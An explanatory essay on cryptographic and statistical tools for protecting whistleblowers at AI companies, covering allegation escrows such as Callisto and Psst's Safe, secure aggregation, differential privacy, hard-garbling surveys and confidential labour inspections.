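The Right to Warn letter called for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns. Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, gives a bad and a good example of such a process in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, where he writes that "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation". The bad example is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and may keep an embarrassing concern quiet. In the good example, the report goes at the same time to every director, a regulator and a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power.

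Ring signatures and zero-knowledge proofs suit this design well. The engineer could send one signed message to all these people, and each could check it without asking the company or learning the engineer's name. Outside experts can check the mathematics and the code much more easily than they can check a promise to ignore a hotline's metadata.

But they cover only part of the process. The engineer still needs a safe device and an anonymous route such as Tor. The letter also asked for a channel for former employees, many of whom have lost the account they would need for an email proof. And the board and the regulator would have to agree to accept such messages and act on them.

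### Real employees, false reports

Even a perfect proof of employment doesn't show that the report is true. An employee can misread a test, repeat a rumour or try to damage a manager. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator receives 100 anonymous warnings about AI labs in a year. Staff send 20, of which 14 are right, and outsiders send 80, of which four are right. If all the staff attach a proof and no outsider can, a warning with a proof has a 70% chance of being right, compared with 18% for a warning picked at random. That would help the regulator decide what to read first, but six of the 20 warnings with a proof would still be wrong. A regulator that read only those 20 would also miss four true warnings, perhaps from contract red-teamers who have no email address at the lab's domain.

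Impostors may sometimes attach a proof too. Trapp reports that Psst's fieldwork found outsiders rarely pose as insiders at places such as government agencies and large technology companies. Trapp also says the lawyers or journalists who read the reports would filter out false ones. AI labs may attract more determined impostors, because spies have good reasons to target them. A spy who steals one employee's password could pass most tests based on a work account.

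Londhe and colleagues assume that mail servers are honest, but the lab runs its own and can create as many staff addresses as it likes. It could also send the regulator a dozen reassuring messages from employees who don't exist, each with a valid proof. To find out who is right, the regulator would need to see the test results or hear from people it can question.

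## Can several people's reports be combined before anyone is exposed?

A regulator has more reason to believe a warning from four engineers than the same warning from one, and a company would find it harder to dismiss all four. But people usually speak up one at a time, and the first takes most of the risk without knowing whether anyone will follow. Cryptographers have two ways to ease this problem. *Secure aggregation* computes a total over many people's answers without revealing any single answer. An *allegation escrow* keeps each report sealed until a set number of matching reports has arrived.

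### Counting answers nobody can see

Suppose a regulator asks an engineer and two colleagues at a lab whether the company hid a dangerous test result. The engineer answers yes, the second person no and the third yes. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. Three organisations each run a server. These might be the regulator, a university and a trade union, which are unlikely to work together against the staff.

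Each person splits their answer into three numbers and sends one to each server. Cryptographers call this *secret sharing*. The sums are *modulo* 101, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts, so 103 becomes 2. The engineer picks 37 and 80 at random, then chooses 86 as the third number because the three add up to 203, which leaves a remainder of 1. The other two do the same with their own answers:

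| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineer (yes) | 37 | 80 | 86 | 203 | 1 |
| Second person (no) | 64 | 15 | 22 | 101 | 0 |
| Third person (yes) | 9 | 52 | 41 | 102 | 1 |
| Server's total, modulo 101 | 9 | 46 | 48 | 103 | 2 |

Each server publishes only its total. The three totals add up to 103, so two people answered yes. Someone who broke into servers A and B would find the engineer's 37 and 80, but couldn't tell whether the missing number was 86, which would make the answer yes, or 85, which would make it no. They would need the engineer's numbers from all three servers to learn the answer.

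Because the servers can't see the answers, a dishonest participant can send something other than a 0 or a 1. If two people answer yes and a manager submits three numbers that add up to 100, the total becomes 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, so the servers count one yes instead of two. Prio, a system that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh published in 2017, rejects such answers. Each participant attaches a proof, also split into shares, which the servers use together to check that the answer is a 0 or a 1 without learning which. The manager can still lie by answering no, but can't cancel anyone else's yes.

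Even a correct total can expose someone. Suppose five of the six engineers who ran the cyberattack test have answered and the total of yes answers is 2. If the sixth answers the next day and the total rises to 3, anyone who compares the totals can tell, without breaking the cryptography, that the sixth said yes. The regulator can avoid this by publishing one total after a closing date, but the problem returns if it repeats the survey after someone joins the team. Adding random noise to each total would make the comparison less reliable. The company could also work out one engineer's answer by asking the other five how they voted and subtracting their yes answers from the total, and a total of 6 would reveal that everyone said yes.

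A total is also a poor way to describe a danger. If four of six engineers say the company hid a result, the regulator has a reason to inspect but doesn't know which files to ask for. The regulator also had to know enough already to ask the engineers that question.

### The disadvantage of going first

Allegation escrows can hold whole reports. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed them mainly for sexual harassment at universities. It argues that victims avoid making the first complaint because a lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish, and because they may be unsure whether the behaviour was serious enough to report until somebody else objects to it. An engineer worried about a dangerous but lawful model release could hesitate for both reasons.

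An escrow holds the first person's report, and nobody acts on it until a second person accuses the same individual. Neither person knows whether they are first. Because the first report isn't public, the second person can't copy it, so similar details make both reports more believable unless the two have secretly agreed on a story.

An escrow can also keep complaints from reaching anyone. Ayres and Unkovic modelled a university where some professors harass up to four students each, using best guesses gathered informally from professors and students. In the main version, 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. Once one opened, 5% of those victims would use it instead, as would 15% of those who would otherwise have stayed silent. When release required two complaints about the same professor, the chance that a harassing professor would face an investigation rose from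 27.3% to 31.2%, but nearly three-quarters of the escrowed complaints were never matched. When release required three, 97.1% stayed sealed and investigations became less likely.

When 70% of victims were already willing to complain directly, the escrow slightly lowered the chance of an investigation, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some of them left their complaint in the escrow instead and it was never released. The inputs are guesses, so the exact percentages mean little, but the direction makes sense. An escrow is most useful where most people keep quiet and several of them know about the same wrongdoing.

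Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors report alone at any time. They also worry that authorities who get used to matched complaints may take a single one less seriously, which would be bad for an engineer who is the only person to notice a danger.

### What happened at Callisto

The US nonprofit Callisto tried the idea at universities. A student could write a time-stamped record of a sexual assault and keep it private, send it to the university, or ask Callisto to notify the university only if another student named the same person. By the 2017–18 academic year, 162,000 students had access.

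*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites two figures: survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. An article in a student newspaper, The Torch's *Project Callisto* (2017), attributes the first figure to Callisto's own research. Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* later put it at six times.

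These comparisons can't show how much difference the site made, because survivors chose whether to visit it. Only 9.1% of undergraduates with access had ever visited, and someone who looks up a reporting site is probably already thinking about reporting. Suppose half of the survivors who were considering a report made one, compared with a tenth of the rest. If everyone considering a report visited the site and no one else did, visitors would be five times as likely to report as non-visitors, even if the site had no effect. People who look for help soon after an assault are also likely to report sooner.

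The figures also cover everything Callisto offered, including private records and direct reporting. Its matching results were more modest. Students entered 30.1% of completed records into the escrow, and 15% of the records entered in 2017–18 had a match, compared with 10% of all those entered since the 2015 launch. The New York Health Foundation, which funded a pilot, found that some administrators thought matching was of limited use because the perpetrator might come from outside the university.

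Callisto then designed a version for workplaces, which Rajan, Qin and colleagues describe in *Callisto* (2018). It uses another form of secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, in which the secret is the height where a line crosses the vertical axis. Each report comes with one point on a line, and two people who accuse the same person get points on the same line. Suppose the secret key is 40 and the line rises by 7 with each step to the right. One user's point is 3 steps along at height 61, and another's is 10 steps along at height 110. Countless lines pass through either point, but only one passes through both. It rises 49 in the 7 steps between them, or 7 per step, so anyone with both points can go back 3 steps from 61 to reach 40 and use that key to help unlock the reports.

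Even after a match, only an outside lawyer can read the details. Callisto's staff never hold a key, so a court can't compel the organisation to decrypt a report. The lawyers hold keys, but Callisto designed their role so that legal privilege would cover what users tell them. An AI escrow would need similar protection, because a company looking for a source could go to court to get the escrow's records.

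### When the accused files a report

An executive who suspects that someone has reported him can try to find out by filing fake reports against himself, which is known as a *probing attack*. In an example from *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019), an escrow opens reports once it has three against the same person, and the executive submits two under false names. If there is already one genuine report, all three open, and the escrow contacts the executive as one of the supposed accusers. He then knows that a real accuser exists and may be able to guess who it is.

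Callisto's workplace design was open to this attack because a user could replace their own identity with random characters or a colleague's identity. Kuykendall and colleagues also found that a user working with whoever ran the database could count the reports against a particular person, and that the server that helped create the keys could see when each user filed.

Their alternative, WhoToo, imitates a system of sealed envelopes. Each accuser writes the name of the accused on the outside and puts their own name inside. A trusted person sorts the envelopes into piles by the name of the accused and opens a pile once it holds enough envelopes. WhoToo replaces that person with several servers, which keep even the accused's name encrypted until enough reports name the same person. Users must register with a real identity document and sign each report with a group signature. A set number of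 servers, rather than a single manager, must cooperate to unmask a signer, and they are supposed to do so only after enough reports have arrived.

The executive could still persuade two registered friends to file fake reports. But opening the reports would reveal the friends' names along with everyone else's, and the friends might be punished.

### Secure Allegation Escrows, step by step

WhoToo uses the same threshold for everybody. Arun and colleagues' system, Secure Allegation Escrows, lets each person choose how much company they want before their report comes out. It divides the work among several organisations, and someone who controls fewer than half of them can't read a sealed report or identify its author. It works like this:

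1. **Registration.** The engineer proves their identity to a certifying body, such as the employer or a service that checks passports. They then create several one-time keys and give each escrow organisation a share of each. The organisations jointly approve the keys without any of them seeing a whole one. They also keep records that would let a majority link a key to the engineer's name later.
2. **Filing.** Using Tor, the engineer submits one approved key, an encrypted report, and shares of the key that decrypts it. They also submit shares of a short description, chosen from menus, of who did what. Finally, they set a threshold, which is the smallest number of matching reports, including their own, that must come out together.
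3. **Matching.** The organisations jointly scramble each description in such a way that identical descriptions give identical results. They can then find matches without reading the descriptions.
4. **Thresholds.** They look for a group of matching reports that is large enough for everyone in it.
5. **Release.** A majority combine their shares, decrypt the reports in that group, and pass the texts and the authors' names to an agreed authority, such as a regulator.

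Suppose three people report the same wrongdoing to the escrow and set thresholds of 2, 3 and 5. The escrow releases nothing, because only the first person would accept being released in a pair, and releasing all three reports would break the promise to the person who chose 5. A fourth person then files with a threshold of 3. The escrow can now release the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3, because each of those people has at least as much company as they asked for. The report with a threshold of 5 stays sealed until a fifth person files with a threshold of 5 or less.

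This flexibility could have made probing easier. An executive could file a fake report with a threshold of 1,000, corrupt one of the organisations, and look for matches with no risk of the fake opening. Arun and colleagues therefore allow comparisons only between reports that need the same number of further matches. A fake that matches a genuine report will then open when that report does, if it ever does, with the executive's name attached.

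Timing can also give someone away. If an executive mistreats an engineer on Monday and a corrupt organisation sees a new report on Wednesday, the executive can guess who wrote it. Arun and colleagues propose that the honest organisations file decoy reports at random times. For the same reason, they recommend that all staff register when they join a company.

Binding every report to a real person deters only people who fear being caught. An executive who filed a false accusation against himself would struggle to explain it. But a manager at an AI lab could file a vague concern about a safety test, find out that an engineer had done the same, and later insist that the concern was sincere. A spy using a stolen account would also have little to fear.

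Under the same rule, the authority learns the engineer's name as soon as the report opens, so an anonymous report becomes a confidential one.

### Matching warnings about a model

All these systems were built to match reports about an accused person, whom two strangers can identify by the same name, phone number or email address. A warning about AI is often about a decision or a model instead. One of the six engineers might choose "dangerous capability" from a menu, while another chooses "misleading safety claims" and a third names the executive who approved the release. The escrow would find no match, even though all three were describing the same test. A broader label such as "AI safety" would match their reports, but it could also match one engineer's report with that of a colleague worried about how a chatbot responds to teenagers. The escrow would then open the engineer's report before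 anyone else had reported the same problem.

Reports may also go unmatched because too few people know about the danger. In Ayres and Unkovic's main model, 14% of all victims end up using the escrow. If each of the engineer's five teammates independently had the same chance of filing a report, there would be a 53% chance that at least one did and a 15% chance that at least two did. If only two other people knew, the chance of at least one match would be 26%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone picks the same labels.

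A low threshold gives the engineer little protection, though. Arun and colleagues point out that accusing an employer with one or two others may not be much better than doing it alone, and suggest that a threshold of 50, or even 5,000, might be more suitable. A team of six can never reach either number. Combining reports also doesn't enlarge the group of possible sources. If the company learns that two of the six reported, each of the six is twice as likely to be a source as when only one did.

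Waiting for a second report may also be dangerous, because the company could release the model before one arrives. Ayres and Unkovic want escrows to make it easy to turn a sealed complaint into a direct one. An AI escrow could prompt depositors to consider this as a release date approaches.

The benefit of a second report is also less clear for AI safety. A second accuser can change the outcome of a harassment case, but one detailed report about a safety test could be enough to lead a regulator to the files. Two matching reports could also both be wrong if the engineers misread the same result.

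An escrow seems more useful when several people each know part of the story. One employee may have seen the test result while another knows what the company told the government. Trapp quotes Ed Pierson, a whistleblower on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, who believes the public might have had a fuller picture earlier if he could have connected with other employees. An escrow could also help staff who are unsure whether a danger that breaks no law is serious enough to report, since they would learn from a match that someone else was worried.

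When staff already agree on a demand, such as repeating a cyberattack test before release, they can avoid the matching problem by signing the same text. *SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) describes a petition that encrypts each signature and reveals them only if enough people sign. With such a petition, the four OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously could have agreed to add their names if, say, twenty colleagues did the same. But people have to read a petition before they sign it, so the employer would probably see it too and could start asking who wrote it.

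### Psst's digital safe

The nonprofit Psst runs an escrow, called the Safe, that people at AI companies can already use. It began taking submissions in January 2025, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2025). Psst says the Safe is for tech employees with concerns "particularly regarding AI or unethical corporate practices".

An engineer opens the Safe on a personal device with no work software on it and describes the concern. The deposit can be a small piece of information, and the engineer doesn't have to know whether anyone has broken the law. The browser encrypts the deposit. The engineer can ask to speak to a lawyer for free straight away, or ask for contact only if someone else raises a similar concern. Psst needs some way to reach them before it can do anything with the deposit, but they can stay anonymous by giving an email address that has no connection to their name.

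The first version of the Safe matches deposits by company name and area of work, which it leaves unencrypted so that Psst's legal team can read them. If two deposits match and the depositors have asked to be told about matches, the lawyers decrypt both and contact each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they decide to act together. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that Psst's staff were still matching deposits themselves.

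This requires more trust than Secure Allegation Escrows would. Only the legal team has the decryption key, so a thief who copied the database could not read the concerns, but the lawyers could open a deposit early. Psst says it will fight any attempt to force it to hand over deposits, and that its conversations with depositors are legally privileged. The two unencrypted fields could also help identify a depositor, since "safety testing" at a small lab may describe only a handful of people. But a lawyer who reads two matched deposits can tell whether they concern the same test before anything goes further.

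Psst wants to reduce its own access, and its *Safe* page says that later versions will look for patterns across encrypted deposits. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a prototype for this, the Rendezvous Protocol. The whistleblower's device encrypts a report so that only the chosen recipient can read it, then splits the result among independent servers. The servers release their pieces once enough reports have the same company and issue tags. The lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue tag. Even if all the servers' operators colluded, they would have only the encrypted text. The lab also explored running the matching program inside a protected part of a processor that the server's owner can't inspect. Trapp notes that some makers of these chips have a history of security flaws, and suggests combining hardware from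 several of them.

Fixed tags would still fail to match reports from two people who label the same problem differently. Jennifer Gibson, one of Psst's founders, has sketched a version in which a closed language model compares the reports themselves. Gibson told TIME that the aim is a system where "even I don't see it unless there's a match". The model could match a report labelled "dangerous capability" with one labelled "misleading safety claims" if both concern the same test. It could also match unrelated reports by mistake, and a lawyer would then read a report from someone who had agreed to that only if there was a real match.

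Gibson told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 employees in a trial version of the Safe. One came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who later sued Meta under his own name over alleged security failings. Because the 55 employees were spread across technology companies and government, two people from the same AI lab are unlikely to have described the same problem. For now, an engineer with an urgent warning would probably do better to use the Safe to ask for a lawyer at once than to wait for a match.

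## What can differential privacy do for someone who reports?

An escrow is little help to an engineer whose colleagues never file a matching report. In a survey, everyone gets the same question, so nobody has to come forward first. But a "yes" is dangerous if the answers leak, and even an exact total can expose someone. Adding random errors to the answers, or to the total, makes it harder to work out what any one person said. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an observer sees, so it measures how much protection the errors give.

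### Epsilon and delta

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. Imagine two versions of a survey that differ only in one engineer's answer, which is yes in *D* and no in *D′*. *M* is the procedure that adds errors and releases a result, and *S* is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

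Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become when one person changes their answer. If ε and δ are both 0, no one's answer affects the result, so the survey is useless. If ε is 0.1, a result can become about 11% more likely, and if ε is 5, it can become about 148 times as likely.

Delta (δ) is roughly the permitted chance of breaking that limit. It has to be very small, because with δ at 0.01, a procedure could pick about two of 200 people at random, publish their true answers, and still meet the definition.

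When δ is 0, the survey can multiply the odds an employer gives that any one person is the source by at most *e*^ε. Suppose the employer thinks the engineer is one of six equally likely sources, which is odds of 1 to 5. If *e*^ε is 3, the odds can rise to at most 3 to 5, or from a probability of 17% to 38%. The limit covers only what the employer learns from the survey, not from access logs or emails.

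### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed a way to protect survey answers in 1965, four decades before anyone defined differential privacy. In one version, each person privately flips two coins. Anyone who gets two heads gives the opposite of their true answer and everyone else tells the truth, so each person answers truthfully with probability 75%.

Someone whose true answer is yes says yes 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes 25% of the time. Either answer is therefore three times as likely from someone for whom it is true as from someone for whom it is false. So *e*^ε = 0.75/0.25 = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

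The surveyor can still estimate the share of people who meant yes. If that share is *s*, the expected share who say yes is 0.75*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*), or 0.25 + 0.5*s*. The surveyor can therefore estimate *s* by subtracting 0.25 from the observed share who said yes and doubling the result.

The method depends on people giving the answer the coins require. A frightened employee with nothing to report may get two heads and still say no, to avoid suspicion. Each person who does this makes the remaining yes answers more suspicious, and if everyone does it, the only yes answers will come from people with something to report. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues call this method *soft garbling* in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), and cite earlier research in which people often ignored the instructions and gave the safest answer.

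### Hard garbling

With *hard garbling*, the survey software adds the errors. It records every "yes" correctly but changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes". Nobody can opt out of the randomising, so a recorded "yes" stays deniable even if every frightened employee answers "no".

| | Randomised response, 75% truthful | Hard garbling, 20% of "no" switched |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a recorded "yes" from someone who means yes | 75% | 100% |
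| Chance of a recorded "yes" from someone who means no | 25% | 20% |
| Effect of a recorded "yes" on the odds against a person | Multiplied by 3 | Multiplied by 5 |
| Effect of a recorded "no" on those odds | Divided by 3 | Reduced to zero |

A recorded "no" certainly came from someone who answered no. Hard garbling at this rate therefore fails the definition of differential privacy unless δ is at least 0.8, which is far too high for the guarantee to be meaningful. This failure is less serious because employers rarely punish people for having no complaint, but each recorded "no" still rules out one more person who could have reported.

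*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) explains why an organisation might want to record false complaints. In its model, an official wants to catch corrupt managers, and each manager has an employee who knows the truth. If the official investigates only after a complaint, any investigation shows the manager that the employee complained. The manager can therefore threaten terrible revenge if an investigation happens. The threat keeps the employee quiet, so the official receives no complaints. The manager loses almost nothing by making this threat, because there is never a need to carry it out.

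If some investigations happen without a complaint, the manager will sometimes have to punish an employee who stayed silent or else drop the threat, which makes intimidation harder to sustain. The official could choose some investigations at random, but Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into the way the system records answers. Employees can then see for themselves why a recorded complaint proves little.

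Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer one real example. Until 2004, a British accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, investigated companies only when it received a complaint. It then began checking a number of companies every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. A company's auditor, who is well placed to notice false accounts, could now complain without an investigation immediately implicating them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote. British listed companies also moved to new international accounting standards in 2005, which could by itself have produced more complaints.

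Deniability protects malicious employees as well as honest ones. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions, although false accusations slightly biased the results. The paper's theory predicts that randomised response is no better than asking directly. Randomised response did better than that in the experiments, but participants' behaviour moved towards the prediction when they could learn from other people's experience. It may therefore be good enough for a single survey but not for one that a company repeats every year.

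### From 200 staff to eight

Suppose the board of an AI company asks 200 staff whether they have seen the company misdescribe a safety test. Ten say yes. The software switches each of the 190 "no" answers with a probability of 20%, which adds 38 on average, so the board should expect 48 recorded yeses. If *y* is the recorded share and π is the switching rate, the estimate of the true share is

(*y* − π) / (1 − π) = (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 5%.

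The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is about 3.4 percentage points. If the records leak, a given "yes" has only a 21% chance (10 out of 48) of being real.

The board learns less than the 5% figure suggests. Even if nobody had said yes, it would see 40 recorded yeses on average, and 48 or more about one time in ten. Randomised response would be worse, with a standard error of about 6.1 percentage points. If the board and staff trusted someone with the true answers, that person could add a single random error to the total. At ε = ln 3, a standard method adds an error of about 1.3 people, or 0.6 points in this survey. Servers using secure aggregation could in principle add the same error without seeing anyone's answer.

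The software can also fix the number of switches in advance, which Boudreau and colleagues call *blocked* garbling. It picks exactly 40 of the 200 people and records "yes" for them whatever they say. On average two of the 40 will have said yes anyway, so the expected count is still 48, but the standard error falls to about 0.8 points.

Fixing the number of switched answers can both protect and weaken privacy. Safely Report's *Garbling*, the guide to a survey program that uses the method, warns that independent switching may not change any answers in a small group. If one of eight people says yes, there is a 21% chance that the software switches none of the other seven answers, leaving the reporter's "yes" as the only one on file. A fixed number prevents that. But anyone who knows that the software forced 40 yeses and counts 48 in total can be sure that at least eight are real. Boudreau and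 colleagues therefore think independent switching may be better where leaks are a serious worry.

With eight staff, independent switching gives the board almost no evidence of whether anyone made a real report. One real report would raise the expected number of recorded yeses from 1.6 to 2.4, and the chance of seeing two or more from 50% to 79%.

Repeating the survey weakens the protection. Suppose the 200 staff answer every month and the software chooses afresh each time which answers to switch. Someone who always says no has only a 1 in 125 chance of three recorded yeses in a row, so this would happen to one or two of the 190. All ten real reporters would have three yeses, so an employer with the records could be about 87% sure that anyone with three yeses was a real reporter. With randomised response, the values of ε add up, and three rounds could multiply the odds that someone reported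 by as much as 27. The software could instead make one random choice per person and keep it, but then anyone whose record changed from "no" to "yes" must really have reported something.

### 2,245 garment workers in Bangladesh

The first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory was in Bangladesh. Boudreau and colleagues worked with a clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. In 2021, interviewers from a university research institute phoned 2,245 workers at two of its factories outside working hours. They asked each worker whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

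The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, balanced by production team and sex. Interviewers asked 1,176 people directly. They told the other 1,069 that the system would record at least one in every five answers as "yes", so nobody who said yes would be the only one. Some groups also got one or both of two other treatments. In one, interviewers chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. In the other, they left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. The comparison group got direct questions and neither treatment.

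One interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers. The researchers dropped that person's 101 interviews, and one with a worker under 18, which left 2,143. After correcting for the switched answers, they found large increases:

| Type of harassment | Reported in the comparison group | Rise with hard garbling, in points | Rise in per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 | 290% |
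| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 | 271% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 45% |

The two largest percentages are less certain than they look because the comparison group had about 390 people, so 1.5% and 1.8% are only six or seven workers each. Among everyone who got direct questions, with or without the other treatments, 1.9% reported physical harassment and 2.8% sexual harassment. The estimates with hard garbling were 5.7% and 7.7%, so reporting still roughly tripled even against this larger group.

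Neither of the other treatments clearly helped. Building trust may have encouraged women to report but discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the team questions may have slightly increased reports of physical harassment, but it had no detectable effect on reports of the other two types. Some evidence suggests that both treatments worked better when combined with hard garbling.

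It is less certain that deniability caused the increase, because the hard-garbling script also told workers that it was safe to report an issue, and the direct script did not. To check whether this reassurance mattered, Boudreau and colleagues looked at another sensitive question that interviewers asked everyone directly, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave. Workers who had just heard the reassuring script were no more likely to say yes. Confusion was not the main cause either, since counting everyone who failed a comprehension question as a "no" still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points. The researchers accept that these checks don't settle the matter.

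*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, a December 2025 plan by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, proposed a larger trial to test whether people respond to the amount of protection. It would survey 5,377 workers and give them all similar reassurances, but the software would switch 20% of answers for one group and only 1% for another. If the amount of protection matters, the first group should report more. Workers would also say whether an accident had killed anyone at their factory, and the researchers could compare their answers with newspaper reports to see whether hard garbling produces false yeses. According to the plan, a community survey and a pilot had already replicated the main result.

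The original study also concluded that victims were isolated, because only 8% of teams with at least one report of sexual harassment had a second. The researchers argue that an escrow that waits for a second victim would miss most such cases. But the 8% figure is based on about seven people per team, while the average team had 53 workers. If 7.7% of a whole team had been sexually harassed, that would be about four people. An escrow open to all of them might find a match much more often than the study suggests.

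### Would it work at an AI company?

AI staff and garment workers both have reason to fear retaliation, and engineers would probably understand hard garbling more easily than garment workers would. But any garment worker can know whether a supervisor hit them, while in an AI company of 3,000, only six people may know what happened in a cyberattack test.

If those six said yes in a survey of all 3,000 staff, independent switching would hide them completely. The board would expect about 605 recorded yeses instead of 600, with random variation of about 22 either way. Fixing the number of switches at exactly 600 would make the extra five visible, and each person with a recorded "yes" would have only about a 1% chance of being a real reporter. This would protect reporters very well and give the board a usable signal, but only if everyone else answered correctly. If 1% of the other staff said yes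 because they misread the question or were thinking of a different test, their 30 yeses would far outnumber the real six. In Bangladesh, 4.8% of the workers in the hard-garbling groups got both comprehension questions wrong. Surveying only the six would avoid that problem, but the group would be too small.

The method would work better for questions that many employees can answer. A regulator could ask staff at several companies whether managers had pressed them to shorten a safety test, then inspect the company with the highest estimate. The result could justify an inspection but not a penalty. The Bangladesh researchers similarly say in VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) that garbled reports might justify sending a manager on a training course, while dismissal would need further investigation.

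Staff would also have to trust whoever runs the software. The interviewers in Bangladesh heard each worker's true answer before the system switched any. If an AI company ran its own survey, it could keep the true answers and tell staff that it had switched some of them. Much of that risk would go away if the software switched answers on the employee's own device and its code were public and checked by outside engineers.

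### A single warning

Even a perfectly run survey gives one engineer very little influence. Suppose a regulator inspects whenever the number of yeses passes a threshold, set so that it would inspect 5% of the time without the engineer's report. The engineer's true answer can raise that chance to at most 15% with randomised response at ε = ln 3, and to at most 25% with hard garbling that switches 20% of answers independently. A larger ε would give the engineer's answer more influence, but it would also let an employer with the records be more certain who gave it.

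Fixing the number of switches avoids this limit, because in a survey with 40 forced "yes" answers, a 41st must be real. The regulator would know that somebody had a concern, but not which model it was about or which file to open. Hard garbling works only for yes-or-no questions. To hide a detailed warning this way, the software would have to invent detailed false warnings about tests that never took place, and the regulator would have to investigate those too.

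## Can an investigator act on a tip without revealing it?

Suppose the engineer's warning reaches a regulator through Tor, and nothing in the text identifies the sender. Ten days later, an inspector arrives at the company and asks about cyberattack tests. The company has never seen the report, but it can guess that one exists, and it knows which six people ran the tests. Chassang and Padró i Miquel proposed carrying out some investigations without a complaint. Labour inspectors have used a similar idea since the 1940s, and two computer scientists have now worked out how much protection it can guarantee.

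### Inspectors who must not say why they came

The *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* is a 1947 treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Unless national law makes an exception, Article 15(c) requires inspectors to keep the source of any complaint "absolutely confidential" and to "give no intimation to the employer" that a complaint led to the visit.

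The ILO's *The inspection visit*, a training module for new inspectors, describes how to investigate a complaint without revealing it. The inspector can behave as though the visit is routine while making sure to cover the subject of the complaint. Interviewing as many workers as possible stops any one of them from standing out. The inspector should normally arrive unannounced, because an employer with advance notice could hide documents or harass the person it suspects of complaining. The module also describes "blitz" visits, in which inspectors go to many workplaces in one area or industry within a few days. An employer visited during a blitz would find it hard to tell whether a complaint had prompted the visit.

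The pretence can be awkward to keep up. Irish inspectors, for example, must explain the nature and purpose of a visit before they start. They can truthfully say they have come to check wage records, but they can't claim to have picked the company at random.

Two other features of labour inspection would suit AI inspection. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) extend the duty of confidentiality to everyone who works for the inspectorate. The convention also lets inspectors alert the authorities to abuses that the law doesn't specifically cover. An AI inspector with the same power could follow up a warning about a dangerous but lawful release.

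Calling a visit routine hides a tip well only if routine visits are common. Suppose 5% of companies have a complaint made against them each year, and inspectors visit all of them. If inspectors also visit 2% of the other companies, an employer they visit can be 72% sure that somebody complained. If they visit half of the others, the figure falls to 10%. But an employer that has just had a row with its safety team may already think a complaint is as likely as not. Even if inspectors visit half of the companies without complaints, a visit would make that employer 67% sure.

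### A limit on what audits reveal

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, look for a guarantee that holds whatever the employer already believes. In their model, an auditor oversees several companies and chooses one to audit at each step, say once a month. The auditor keeps secret the *report stream*, a table of how many reports arrive about each company each month, but everyone can see the *audit transcript*, the list of companies audited, in order. After an audit, earlier reports about that company no longer count.

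Richter and Kusner treat the employer as the adversary. They assume the worst case, in which the employer knows exactly how the auditor makes decisions and knows about every report except one. The employer then has to work out from the transcript whether the engineer filed the remaining report.

Any method the employer uses will have a false-alarm rate, which is how often it would accuse the engineer if the engineer had not reported. It will also have a detection rate, which is how often it would accuse the engineer if they had. The guarantee is that

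detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ.

This is differential privacy with ε set to 0, so the guarantee depends only on δ. If δ is 0.1, a method that wrongly accuses an innocent engineer 5% of the time can catch a real reporter at most 15% of the time. This limit covers the whole transcript, so the employer can't raise it by watching audits for years.

Suppose the employer starts out thinking that the engineer is equally likely to have reported or not. Its chance of guessing correctly is then

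½ × detection rate + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate) ≤ ½ + δ/2.

Suppose δ is 0.1. If the employer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the engineer reported, the transcript can raise its accuracy from 50% to at most 55%. If it starts out thinking the chance is only 10%, it can be right 90% of the time by always guessing "no", and the transcript can raise that to at most 91%. Whatever the employer believes at the start, the transcript can improve its accuracy by at most δ/2.

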